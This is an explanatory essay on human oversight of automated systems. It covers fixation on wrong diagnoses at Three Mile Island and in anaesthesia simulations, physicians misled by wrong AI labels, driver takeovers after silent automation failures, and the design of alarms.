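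The aircraft would have stayed roughly level with very little help from the pilots. They had 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning, and for part of that time they were correcting the climb. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose. Later the stall warning became misleading, because it stopped as the stall deepened and came back when the flying pilot correctly tried to lower the nose.

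Both copilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but the simulator had presented the fault as a simple disagreement between readings, without the many warnings this crew faced. They had trained for stalls at about 10,000 feet, where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. The accident therefore resembles the unfamiliar condition in Casner's experiment.

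The recorders captured what the pilots did and said. What they were thinking is the investigators' inference, and the BEA usually marks it as such:

| What the BEA infers | How firmly | Recorded evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Startle and emotional shock made the flying pilot's first inputs excessive | "can be explained by" | Large, rapid inputs just after the disconnection |
| He feared that the aircraft was flying too fast | "may have" | He reduced thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes |
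| He followed the flight director, a guidance bar on his display that at times called for a raised nose | "likely" | The aircraft's nose stayed close to the bar |
| The monitoring pilot's wait for the captain made him less able to perceive the stall warning | "possible" | He called the captain repeatedly |

The wording about startle comes from FlightGlobal's quotation of the report. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection to "loss of situation awareness" could also be raised against startle, because the main evidence for it is the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Startle is also too brief to explain more than the first few seconds, and the flying pilot was still raising the nose more than a minute later.

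The fear of flying too fast has better support, because idle thrust and speedbrakes make sense only for an aircraft that needs to slow down. But the same pilot had applied full thrust a minute earlier. The BEA thinks this was probably a reaction to the stall warning, and suggests that he was drawing on a procedure for low altitude, where full thrust and a nose angle of about 12.5 degrees would have been right. If so, he used a frame that came easily to mind but only partly fit the situation.

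It also implies that he heard the warning. The BEA suggests that the monitoring pilot's attention may instead have been elsewhere, but adds that he too may have doubted the warning, as crews in earlier incidents often had. The recordings cannot show which is true. A more noticeable warning might have helped if he did not hear this one, but if he heard and disbelieved it, he needed a reason to trust it.

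## Why do people hold on to a wrong explanation?

A supervisor can hear a warning, understand it and still conclude that it must be false. Fixation is a failure to revise a diagnosis or plan despite available evidence against it. It differs from attentional narrowing, in which people do not take in the evidence. Fixated people may see the evidence and even discuss it, but they explain it in a way that preserves their diagnosis.

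*Behind Human Error*, a book about accidents in fields such as medicine and aviation, calls a wrong judgement a fixation only if the person or team persisted with it over time despite cues that could have led them to revise it, and if the immediate situation biased them towards it. Their first diagnosis usually fits what they knew when they made it. The book warns that investigators who know the outcome can easily exaggerate how clear a cue was.

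It also summarises three patterns that De Keyser and Woods described in 1990:

- "This and nothing else": An anaesthetist decides that a patient has asthma and keeps repeating one treatment for it, although the real problem is a blocked breathing tube.
- "Everything but that": Another anaesthetist suspects asthma, then a collapsed lung, then too little muscle relaxant, but never the tube.
- "Everything is O.K.": The second officer of the Royal Majesty acknowledged reports of lights that should not have been there, and carried on.

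### The blocked breathing tube

Jenny Rudolph observed 39 advanced anaesthesia trainees in a simulation. Each took over the care of a mannequin representing a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed an appendectomy. The patient's oxygen level fell because mucus had partly blocked her breathing tube. Several other causes were plausible, but some evidence contradicted each of them, and treating them brought no lasting improvement.

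Rudolph recorded the diagnoses that the doctors voiced as they worked, and went over the videos with them afterwards. She sorted them into four groups. Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2008), in *The Dynamics of Diagnosing*, give the results:

| Group | Doctors | Diagnoses considered | Times they considered their favourite | Different treatment steps for a diagnosis | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
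| Stalled | 2 (5%) | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fixated | 11 (28%) | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Drifting between ideas | 17 (44%) | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 9 (23%) | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 7 |

In the paper, nine doctors made the correct diagnosis but only seven solved the problem, so two of the adaptive doctors probably identified the blockage without clearing it.

Earlier research on fixation mostly recommended considering more possibilities. That advice would not have helped the drifting doctors, who considered more diagnoses than anyone else and never solved the problem. The adaptive doctors differed from the others in how thoroughly they pursued each diagnosis. *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2007) reports that they worked through the standard treatments and tests for a diagnosis step by step, and turned to another diagnosis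 when those failed. Most of the fixated doctors kept giving the same treatment and came to see the results as support for their diagnosis.

Rudolph sorted the doctors by what they said and did, so the differences in the middle columns partly result from how she sorted them. The last column is better evidence if the outcome did not influence the sorting, but it still comes from trainees facing a single scenario.

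Morrison and colleagues built a computer model to explain how the four patterns arise. In the model, the more plausible a doctor finds the leading diagnosis, the less weight they give to new evidence. This makes the diagnosis seem more plausible still, so a doctor can become more and more sure of a wrong diagnosis while evidence against it keeps arriving.

### Three Mile Island

Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but its core still gave off heat that cooling water had to carry away. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, as designed. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

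The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed.

They also misjudged how much water the system held, because they went by the level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the system's pressure, and that level was rising. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and added about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, an operator, Edward Frederick, shut one pump down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He had been trained to keep the system from "going solid", or filling completely with water, because the pressure then becomes hard to control.

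About a minute later, the leak had lowered the pressure enough that water in the reactor began to boil. Steam bubbles pushed water out of the reactor and into the pressurizer, raising the water level there further and making the system look full.

*Behind Human Error* calls this type of situation a garden-path problem. Strong early cues point to a plausible but wrong answer, and the later cues that point to the right one are usually weaker. At Three Mile Island the later cues arrived among more than 100 alarms, but there were many of them:

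| Time | Evidence of a leak | How the crew responded |
|---|---|---|
| First minutes | Pressure fell while the pressurizer level rose | They cut the flow of emergency water |
| First two hours | The drain pipe beyond the relief valve reached 285°F. A written procedure gave 200°F as a sign of an open valve | They put it down to heat left over from the valve's brief opening, in a pipe that usually ran hot |
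| 4:11 | An alarm reported high water in the sump, the pit that collects leaks in the reactor building | They did not connect it with the valve |
| 4:20 | Instruments counted more neutrons in the core than normal, a sign of steam bubbles | They did not recognise it |
| By 4:39 | The sump held more than six feet of water | They stopped the sump pumps, because the water might be radioactive and they did not know its source |
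| About 5:00 | The main coolant pumps shook violently, because they were pumping steam as well as water | They feared damage, and by 5:41 had turned off all four |

Most of these responses make some sense on their own. The drain pipe had often read about 198°F before the accident because a valve leaked slightly, and operators would want to avoid pumping radioactive water into another building. But a single open valve would have explained all the evidence.

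The crew could also have tested the explanation for the hot pipe. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, expected the pipe to take some time to cool after the valve had opened. If he was right, the temperature should have been falling, and a pipe that stayed hot for an hour would have been evidence against his explanation.

It is less clear what changed the crew's minds. George Kunder, the plant's technical superintendent, arrived at about 4:45 and later testified that he had never seen the level so high with the pressure so low. He recognised that this was very unusual but did not find the leak. At about 6:00 Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's manufacturer, asked by telephone whether anyone had shut the block valve, a backup that could seal off the relief valve. Kunder sent somebody to check and was told it was shut. The operators had closed it at 6:22, but perhaps not because of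 Rogers's question. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, and also that he and his colleagues had closed it because they could think of nothing else to do.

*Behind Human Error* reports that it usually takes someone with a fresh point of view to break a fixation. Rogers and the incoming supervisor both fit that finding, but Kunder also arrived with a fresh view, and the valve stayed open for more than an hour and a half after that.

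The crew probably still did not understand the accident when they closed the valve at 6:22. If they had realised that the reactor was short of water, they would presumably have added some at once. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core may have been above the water, but they did not restore the full flow of emergency water until almost an hour after closing the valve, and then kept it on for only 18 minutes.

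Part of this was ignorance, which *Behind Human Error* distinguishes from fixation. Nobody had adequately trained these operators to recognise such a leak. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not state that coolant would keep escaping until somebody closed the block valve. In 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, and the pressurizer level had misled the operators in the same way, although they closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause. Poor training explains the mistake about the water level well, but explains the response to the hot pipe less well, because the crew had a written procedure for that and a reason for setting it aside.

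### The arithmetic of revision

A run of weak clues can overturn even a very confident belief, but only if the supervisor adds them up. Suppose the odds are 999 to 1 that a system is sound. Anomalies then begin to appear, each three times as likely if the system has failed as if it is sound. (The figures are invented.) After n anomalies,

odds of failure = (1/999) × 3ⁿ

| Anomalies | Chance of failure if the supervisor pools them | Chance of failure if the supervisor judges each alone |
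|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 42% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 69% | 0.3% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 0.3% |

Seven anomalies multiply the odds of failure by 2,187, which outweighs the starting odds of 999 to 1 that the system is sound. In the right-hand column, the supervisor sees an anomaly, correctly judges that the system is still almost certainly sound, finds an innocent explanation and goes back to odds of 999 to 1. Each judgement is reasonable by itself, but because the supervisor carries nothing forward from one anomaly to the next, no number of anomalies will convince them that the system has failed.

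People can also fall between these extremes. In Morrison's model, for example, a confident doctor gives new evidence less weight. If a supervisor gives each anomaly a weight w between 0 and 1, each one multiplies the odds by 3ʷ instead of 3. At half weight, it takes 13 anomalies before the supervisor favors the other explanation. At zero weight, anomalies don't change the odds at all, as in the right-hand column.

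Multiplying the probabilities together is right only if the anomalies would be independent in a system that was working properly. One leaky valve could cause seven high readings from the same drain pipe, so those readings don't count as seven separate pieces of evidence. A hot pipe, a flooded sump and shaking pumps are much closer to being independent. If the Three Mile Island crew had been right that nothing was leaking, several unrelated anomalies would have had to occur on the same morning.

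When a miss is worse than a false alarm, a supervisor does not have to wait until failure is more likely than not. If a miss is 100 times as bad, three anomalies justify acting, even though the odds of failure are then only 1 to 37. At Three Mile Island, the operators could act by closing a backup valve.

### Physicians and wrong AI labels

The operators and the anaesthetists were under pressure. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would revise a wrong belief in a calm online task that presented the evidence one patient at a time. Its two experiments had 223 participants in total, who said they worked as doctors and averaged more than ten years of experience.

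Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. Afterwards, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The researchers took the difference, 50, as the correct rating. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it was useless and the correct rating was zero.

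| | "High sensitivity" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Size of the difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: gave the drug | 89% | 56% | 0.91 |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51 | 0.70 |
| Experiment 2: gave the drug | 78% | 37% | 0.95 |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0.69 |

Here d is the average difference between the two groups of patients, divided by how much that difference varied across physicians. A value of 0.8 usually counts as large.

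In the first experiment, physicians believed the label and so withheld an effective drug from an average of about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients. About seven more of those patients would have recovered with it. In the second experiment, the physicians also came to believe that an ineffective drug worked.

The physicians' belief in the labels shaped the evidence they saw. In the first experiment, they treated so many "high sensitivity" patients that they left only about three untreated for comparison, and their rating for that group was wrong. They left many more "low sensitivity" patients untreated, and their average rating for that group was almost exactly right. In both experiments, the ratings for the "high sensitivity" group were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, so many physicians may have reported that percentage without subtracting the recoveries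 that would have happened anyway.

Sixty patients is also not much evidence. In the first experiment, a typical physician could compare about 27 treated patients in one group with about 17 in the other. With groups that small, chance would produce a gap of 14 percentage points or more about one time in three. A physician with good reason to trust the label could therefore sensibly have continued to give it some weight. The belief in the useless drug is harder to defend, because the average physician in the second experiment had treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and both groups tended to recover equally often.

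The experiments don't show that people hold on to AI labels in particular, because neither experiment included labels from another source. The same team had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, without presenting the labels as an AI's work. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug. The task was also much simpler than medical practice, where doctors would know the patient's history and usually have more than two options.

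### When is it reasonable to hold on?

Vinas and colleagues point out that most physicians learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is usually sensible because a properly tested system is based on far more patients than one doctor sees. The researchers had not told these physicians whether the AI had been tested, and think many probably assumed it had. A warning that the system was experimental might have made them take the recoveries more seriously.

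Some contrary evidence is also false. Sensors fail and alarms go off for no reason, so a supervisor who revised the diagnosis after every odd reading would never form a coherent one. *Behind Human Error* describes a conflict between keeping a diagnosis up to date and keeping it coherent, and says that researchers had hardly studied how people manage it.

Testing a diagnosis also takes some persistence. *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* (2009), the published version of the anaesthesia paper, concludes that some confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, helps people solve such problems. A doctor who abandons a diagnosis at the first contrary sign, as the drifting doctors tended to, never tests it enough to rule it out. This conclusion comes from the computer model, so it shows that a little stubbornness could help but not how much would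 be right for a real doctor.

Sticking with a diagnosis is easier to justify when people use it to make a prediction that could turn out wrong, and somebody checks that prediction. It becomes hard to justify when they have to explain away each new anomaly separately, as happened at Three Mile Island.

People can sometimes prevent harm before they have the right explanation. *Behind Human Error* describes an operation in which a patient's blood pressure fell because a large dose of a drug that lowers blood pressure was flowing in by mistake. The team could not find the cause, but the drugs they used to treat the low pressure happened to be ideal for counteracting that drug. They turned their attention to the bags of fluid only when they went to hang another one beside them.

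## How do drivers respond when automated driving fails without warning?

A driver whose car drifts towards the edge of the road can steer it back without knowing what has failed, but may have only a few seconds to notice the drift and act. Many cars on sale have Level 2 automation, which can steer and keep the car's distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver stays responsible for watching the road. Most research on takeovers has studied cars that signal the driver to take control. Fewer experiments omit the signal, so that drivers have to detect the failure themselves.

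### Steering failures of graded severity

In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) put 20 staff and students of the University of Leeds in a simulator that steered itself round a bend at about 18 mph. A few seconds into each 15-second trial, the steering went slightly wrong and the car began to drift. Participants had to keep the car on the road, and took control by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

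The researchers graded each failure by how long the car would take to leave the road if the driver did nothing. For the four failures they repeated most often, this was between 2.2 and 9.6 seconds. In half the trials, participants also had to press a button whenever they heard a target letter in a stream of letters.

Drivers might have taken over at a fixed time after the failure, or waited until the car was a fixed time from the edge. They did something in between. Leaving out one negligible term, the average in the researchers' model is

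time left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × F − 0.10 × L

F is the number of seconds the failure allows, and L is 1 with the listening task and 0 without it. Each extra second that a failure allows therefore adds 0.36 seconds to the safety margin and 0.64 seconds to the reaction time. Without the listening task, the formula gives:

| Time the failure allows | Average reaction time | Average time left at takeover |
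|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |
| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 9.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s |

This is consistent with drivers adding up the error they see, so that a small error over a long time counts as much as a large one over a short time.

The listening task made drivers start correcting their steering about a tenth of a second later, and it made their corrections about 12% smaller for the same remaining margin. These effects did little harm in the simulator, where drivers left the road in only 0.25% of trials.

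The same driver could respond quickly in one trial and slowly in the next. This variation within drivers made up about 61% of the spread in the model's predictions, and differences between drivers made up about 35%. Choosing people with quick average reactions would therefore remove only about a third of the spread.

The model also predicts how often drivers would take over too late, which the researchers defined as having less than half a second left. For a failure that allows two seconds, it predicts that 1.3% of takeovers would be too late, or 4.4% when drivers are also doing the listening task. Two seconds is realistic, because a car that stopped turning at 60 mph on a typical rural bend would leave its lane in 1.6 seconds, and one at 70 mph on a gentle motorway bend would do so in 2.7 seconds.

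Mole and colleagues regard these predictions as a best case, because their drivers met no traffic, looked straight ahead and saw a failure in every trial. Studies of requested takeovers suggest that drivers who don't expect one are about a second slower. On the motorway bend, the average driver in the model takes over with 1.3 seconds left, so a second's delay would leave 0.3 seconds, which is too little. With this delay, the model predicts that the car would leave its lane in more than three-quarters of failures on such bends. However, the extra second comes from studies of a different kind of takeover, and the simulator itself may have slowed drivers, since it didn't move or make vehicle noise.

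### A second task for the eyes

*Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns* (Louw, Kuo and colleagues, 2019) reports another Leeds experiment, this one in a simulator that moves. (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks.) Thirty drivers supervised an automated car on a motorway at 70 mph. The automation switched itself off six times in each of two 12-minute drives, with no warning except a 0.2-degree shift in the steering and a change to a dashboard symbol. In one drive, people read aloud words from roadside signs, which kept their eyes on the road. In the other, they also worked on a touchscreen puzzle.

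Drivers eventually caught all 360 failures, but they took longer when doing the puzzle. Cars strayed into another lane 50 times, 35 of them during the puzzle drive. The paper reports average takeover times of 1.49 seconds with the puzzle and 2.18 seconds without it, which contradicts its conclusion, so the two figures are probably swapped.

Drivers took over faster on bends (about 1.5 seconds) than on straight road (2.4 seconds), yet 32 of the 50 lane departures followed failures on bends. It is easy to notice when a car stops following a bend, but the car also needs more correction.

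I would not read much into the perfect detection rate. The researchers had told drivers that the automation would fail, and it did so every one to three minutes. Average takeover time fell from 2.2 seconds for the first failure on a given type of road to 1.6 seconds for the third, so drivers were learning to expect failures. The distraction was also artificial, because the researchers told drivers that their main goal was to beat their puzzle score.

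### Watching for longer

Neither experiment lasted long enough to test the effects of boredom. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether people become less vigilant over time when they monitor the road from an automated car. Drivers watched a simulated road for hazards that the automation might not detect. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning and tended to react more slowly, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018).

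Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019) reports that in a follow-up by the same group, drivers' ability to react to such hazards fell by as much as 21% after 40 minutes. Greenlee concluded that drivers must stay alert until automation is completely reliable. He told Rice University that the research "clearly shows that is not happening" (*Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers*, 2019).

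Like the people watching Mackworth's clock, the drivers may have become more cautious about responding rather than less attentive. The distinction matters less on the road than in the laboratory, because either change could make a driver respond too late to avoid the hazard.

### Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel

In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars reported three test-track experiments on whether making drivers look ahead is enough to ensure that they respond when automation fails. The participants were 106 Volvo employees who did not work on automation. For half an hour, a Volvo followed another car at 70 km/h, steering and keeping its distance very reliably. Then the car in front swerved to reveal either a car-shaped balloon or a full garbage bag about three seconds ahead.

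The 30 drivers in the first experiment received brief instructions and no reminders to watch the road. More than a third of them looked away for over eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the object appeared. Only one driver had begun to steer before the Volvo braked by itself.

In the other two experiments, the Volvo did not brake. These 76 drivers had fuller instructions, and the car reminded them to watch the road if they looked away too long. Sixty also had training on the car's limitations, including its inability to detect objects on the road. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the object. Half of the 60 had to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of those 30 crashed, compared with seven of the other 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

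Most of the drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car or had realised too late that they needed to act. Paying attention lets a driver notice the bag in the car's path, but a driver who expects the car to avoid it has no reason to steer.

Waiting to see whether the car will brake is dangerous. At 70 km/h, an object three seconds away is about 58 metres ahead, and a car braking hard needs about 24 metres to stop. The driver therefore has about 1.8 seconds before it is too late to stop. For much of that time, a car that is about to brake looks the same as one that isn't. In the Leeds experiments the car did something visibly wrong, whereas here it failed to respond to the object and kept driving as it had for half an hour.

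Half an hour of good automated driving seems to have influenced drivers more than their training did. In the second experiment, five of the 16 drivers hit the bag even though the car had drifted into the next lane about 15 minutes earlier.

The evidence for expectation as the cause has some weaknesses. Drivers rated their trust after the event, so those who had just hit something may have used trust to explain why they did nothing. Attention also played some part. In the third experiment, about six of the 16 drivers who crashed glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who did not. Some drivers reasoned that a collision in a controlled test would probably be harmless. Nobody drove the route manually, so the experiments cannot show how many people would have hit the object without automation.

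### Hazards that the system does not report

In *From Awareness to Intent*, a 2026 paper for the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Wang, Yan and colleagues tried to correct drivers' expectations by showing them what the car had detected. Forty-eight drivers in a moving simulator each faced six hazards that the automation neither avoided nor reported. A windscreen display drew boxes around detected objects for one group, showed the car's planned path to a second, did both for a third and neither for a fourth. When the system failed, the hazard had no box around it, or the planned path ran through it.

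Drivers failed to take over in 32 of the 218 events in the paper's table, or about 15%. The study had 48 drivers with six events each, which should make 288 events, and the paper does not explain the difference. Drivers did worse at night and when the hazard was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. They had about 0.6 seconds less left when they took over at night, and about a second less when the hazard was hidden.

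The displays had no significant direct effect on how often drivers took over. Wang and colleagues argue that the displays had an indirect effect, because drivers with a display rated their own situation awareness higher, and drivers with higher ratings were more likely to take over. But drivers gave these ratings after each event, when they knew how it had ended, so a successful takeover could have raised the rating rather than resulted from greater awareness.

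Awareness ratings were highest with the boxes alone. Drivers trusted the system more when it showed its planned path, with or without boxes, than when it showed nothing, even though it had failed in all six test events. That is worrying because, in the Volvo results, drivers who crashed reported more trust than those who did not.

### How far do the experiments apply to real roads?

| Experiment | Setting | How often failures came | Outcome |
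|---|---|---|---|
| Mole and colleagues | Fixed simulator | Every 15-second trial | Left the road in 0.25% of trials |
| Louw and colleagues | Moving simulator | Every 1–3 minutes | Caught every failure, with 50 lane departures in 356 cases |
| Wang and colleagues | Moving simulator | Six in one drive | No takeover in 32 of 218 events |
| Victor and colleagues, last two experiments | Test track | Once or twice in 30 minutes | 21 of 76 hit the object |

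Drivers did worse where failures were rarer, but the kind of failure also differed between experiments. In the first two, the car left its path, while in the others it mostly continued smoothly towards a hazard. None of the four experiments varied how often the same failure occurred, so their results cannot show whether the rarity or the kind of failure explains the difference.

Comparisons within a simulator probably carry over best to real roads. For example, a second visual task should slow drivers there too, even if the delay is different. Reaction times in seconds are less reliable, and probably too short, because most of these drivers knew that failures were coming. However, Louw and colleagues point out that real danger might make people more alert than a simulator does. The test track had a real car and a rare event, but no traffic and little sense of risk.

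Crash data is more realistic than experimental data, but it doesn't show how often drivers catch a failure, because nobody systematically counts the times a driver steers back and carries on.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not correctly predict her path.

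The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, so that false alarms would not cause violent braking. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Louw and colleagues, writing before the final report, say the software dismissed the woman as a false positive, but the NTSB says it repeatedly misclassified her and then delayed its response as programmed.

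Uber's safety driver was supposed to watch the road, but she had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television programme. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor oversight of its drivers and its failure to address their complacency. Uber had earlier stopped sending a second person in the car.

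Moray and Inagaki's objection to the word "complacency" has little force here. The car was an experimental prototype, and the driver's main task was to watch it. A camera recorded where she looked, so no one needs to infer from the crash itself that she checked too seldom.

### Ford and Tesla

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads while a camera checks that they are watching. In February and March 2024, two Fords using it hit stationary vehicles at night, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and three people died. The NTSB and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, both opened investigations.

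In January 2025 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Ford's system, which covered about 129,000 cars, to an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before a recall or closure. It reported that Ford had designed the system not to respond to some stationary objects when the car was traveling at 62 mph or more, to avoid false detections. Ford had in effect chosen a strict criterion for reporting such objects, which leaves the driver to notice the ones the system misses.

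Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras and needs a driver's supervision. Its software should warn the driver when fog, dust or sun glare impairs the cameras. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that in October 2024 NHTSA began investigating whether FSD can detect this loss of vision and report it. The investigation followed four crashes, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian.

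In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded this investigation to an engineering analysis too, covering 3,203,754 vehicles. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes NHTSA as saying that, in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system "did not detect common roadway conditions that impaired camera visibility" or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla had updated the warning software after the pedestrian's death, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes then under investigation. According to Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026), NHTSA was examining six more incidents and thought gaps in Tesla's data might have led to under-reporting.

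Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm stops working applies directly to these crashes. A driver who sees fog or glare can't tell how much of the cameras' view is lost. The same conditions can also impair the driver's own view, so the driver may be least able to take over when it is most necessary.

The analysis was still open in late July 2026. NHTSA had sent Tesla 24 requests for information on 2 July, with answers due by 12 August, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on reporting by the news site Electrek. The regulator asked about 15 marketing statements that might have led people to overestimate the system. It was also examining a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the alert for impaired cameras from red to yellow and removed its sound.

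## When do alarms help, and when do they make things worse?

Tesla spared drivers a noise when it removed the sound from its camera alert, but some of them may have missed the warning as a result. Everyone who designs an alarm faces this trade-off, and it is hardest when faults are rare.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor checks a system once a minute, and a fault is present in one minute out of 10,000, or about once a week. The alarm catches 99% of faults and goes off falsely in 1% of the fault-free minutes. That sounds like an excellent alarm. But 10,000 minutes contain one fault and 9,999 chances for a false alarm, so the supervisor hears about one true alarm and 100 false ones. The share of alarms that are right, called the positive predictive value, is

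PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

where p is the proportion of minutes with a fault, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. Here it comes to 0.98%, so the alarm is right about once in a hundred times. When the alarm is quiet, on the other hand, the chance that it has missed a fault is only about one in a million.

The designer can raise the threshold to reduce the false alarms. If the alarm's d′ stays at about 4.65, a million minutes (almost two years) with 100 faults would give:

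| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Faults caught | Faults missed | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 94 | 6 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 82 | 18 | 45% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 65 | 35 | 87% |

Going from the first row to the second removes about 1,800 false alarms for each extra fault missed. If a missed fault is more than 1,800 times as bad as a false alarm, the first row seems to be the better choice.

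That conclusion assumes people answer every alarm. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, the share of alarms most people answered roughly matched the share that were true. A supervisor who responded this way here would deal with one fault in the first row, eight in the second, 37 in the third and 56 in the last. The alarm that misses a third of the faults would then protect the system best. So the right threshold depends on how false alarms change people's behaviour.

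### Compliance and reliance

The engineer Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people depend on an alarm. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alert calls for it, and reliance as the tendency not to act while there is no alert. A nurse complies with a monitor by hurrying to the bed when it beeps, and relies on it by doing other work while it is quiet.

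In principle, compliance should depend on how often the alarm is right when it sounds, and reliance on how often it is right when it stays silent. False alarms should therefore reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance. The supervisor in the example should rely on the alarm almost completely. Whether to comply depends on the stakes, since an alarm that is right once in a hundred times is worth answering if ignoring a fault is more than about 100 times as bad as having to check.

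Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students in an experiment described in a 2006 technical report, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, and published in a journal in 2007. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In 40 of the 80 trials, the gauge went out of its permitted range (a failure), and the student had to press a key. One group had no alarm, and a second had an alarm that was always right. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also went off in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The fourth group's alarm never went off falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both faulty alarms were therefore right in 60% of trials, and the researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

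| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Many false alarms | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Time to respond to a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Time to respond after a true alarm | n/a | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Tracking error | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |

(The report's text gives the first two tracking errors the other way round, which contradicts its conclusion that the perfect alarm may have helped, so they are probably swapped there.)

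The effects of misses matched the theory. People whose alarm missed failures watched the gauge themselves, which seems to have hurt their tracking, but when the alarm did go off they responded as fast as people with a perfect one. False alarms did more harm. They slowed responses to true alarms, and people whose alarm gave false alarms detected failures less well than people with no alarm at all. Their tracking also suffered before the alarm had gone off, even though they could trust its silence completely. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduce both reliance (trusting the alarm's silence) and compliance (responding when it goes off).

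One possible reason is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so people come to regard the whole system as unreliable. Another is that this alarm went off in nine trials out of ten, so people expecting it might sensibly have glanced at the gauge beforehand to judge the alarm more quickly. Dixon and colleagues doubt this second explanation because these people took longer to decide, but their experiment can't rule it out. The experiment also differs from a control room where faults are rare, because failures occurred in half of all trials.

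### Do frequent false alarms always lead to neglect?

The students who got many false alarms still agreed with the alarm in 93% of the trials in which it was right. They seem to have lost time because they checked the gauge first. When people can easily check an alarm, false alarms may slow them down without making them ignore real ones.

Air traffic controllers can also check warnings for themselves, because they have the aircraft on radar in front of them. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined about 500 warnings that two aircraft were getting too close. Nearly half were false, but controllers at centres with more false warnings were not more likely to ignore true ones.

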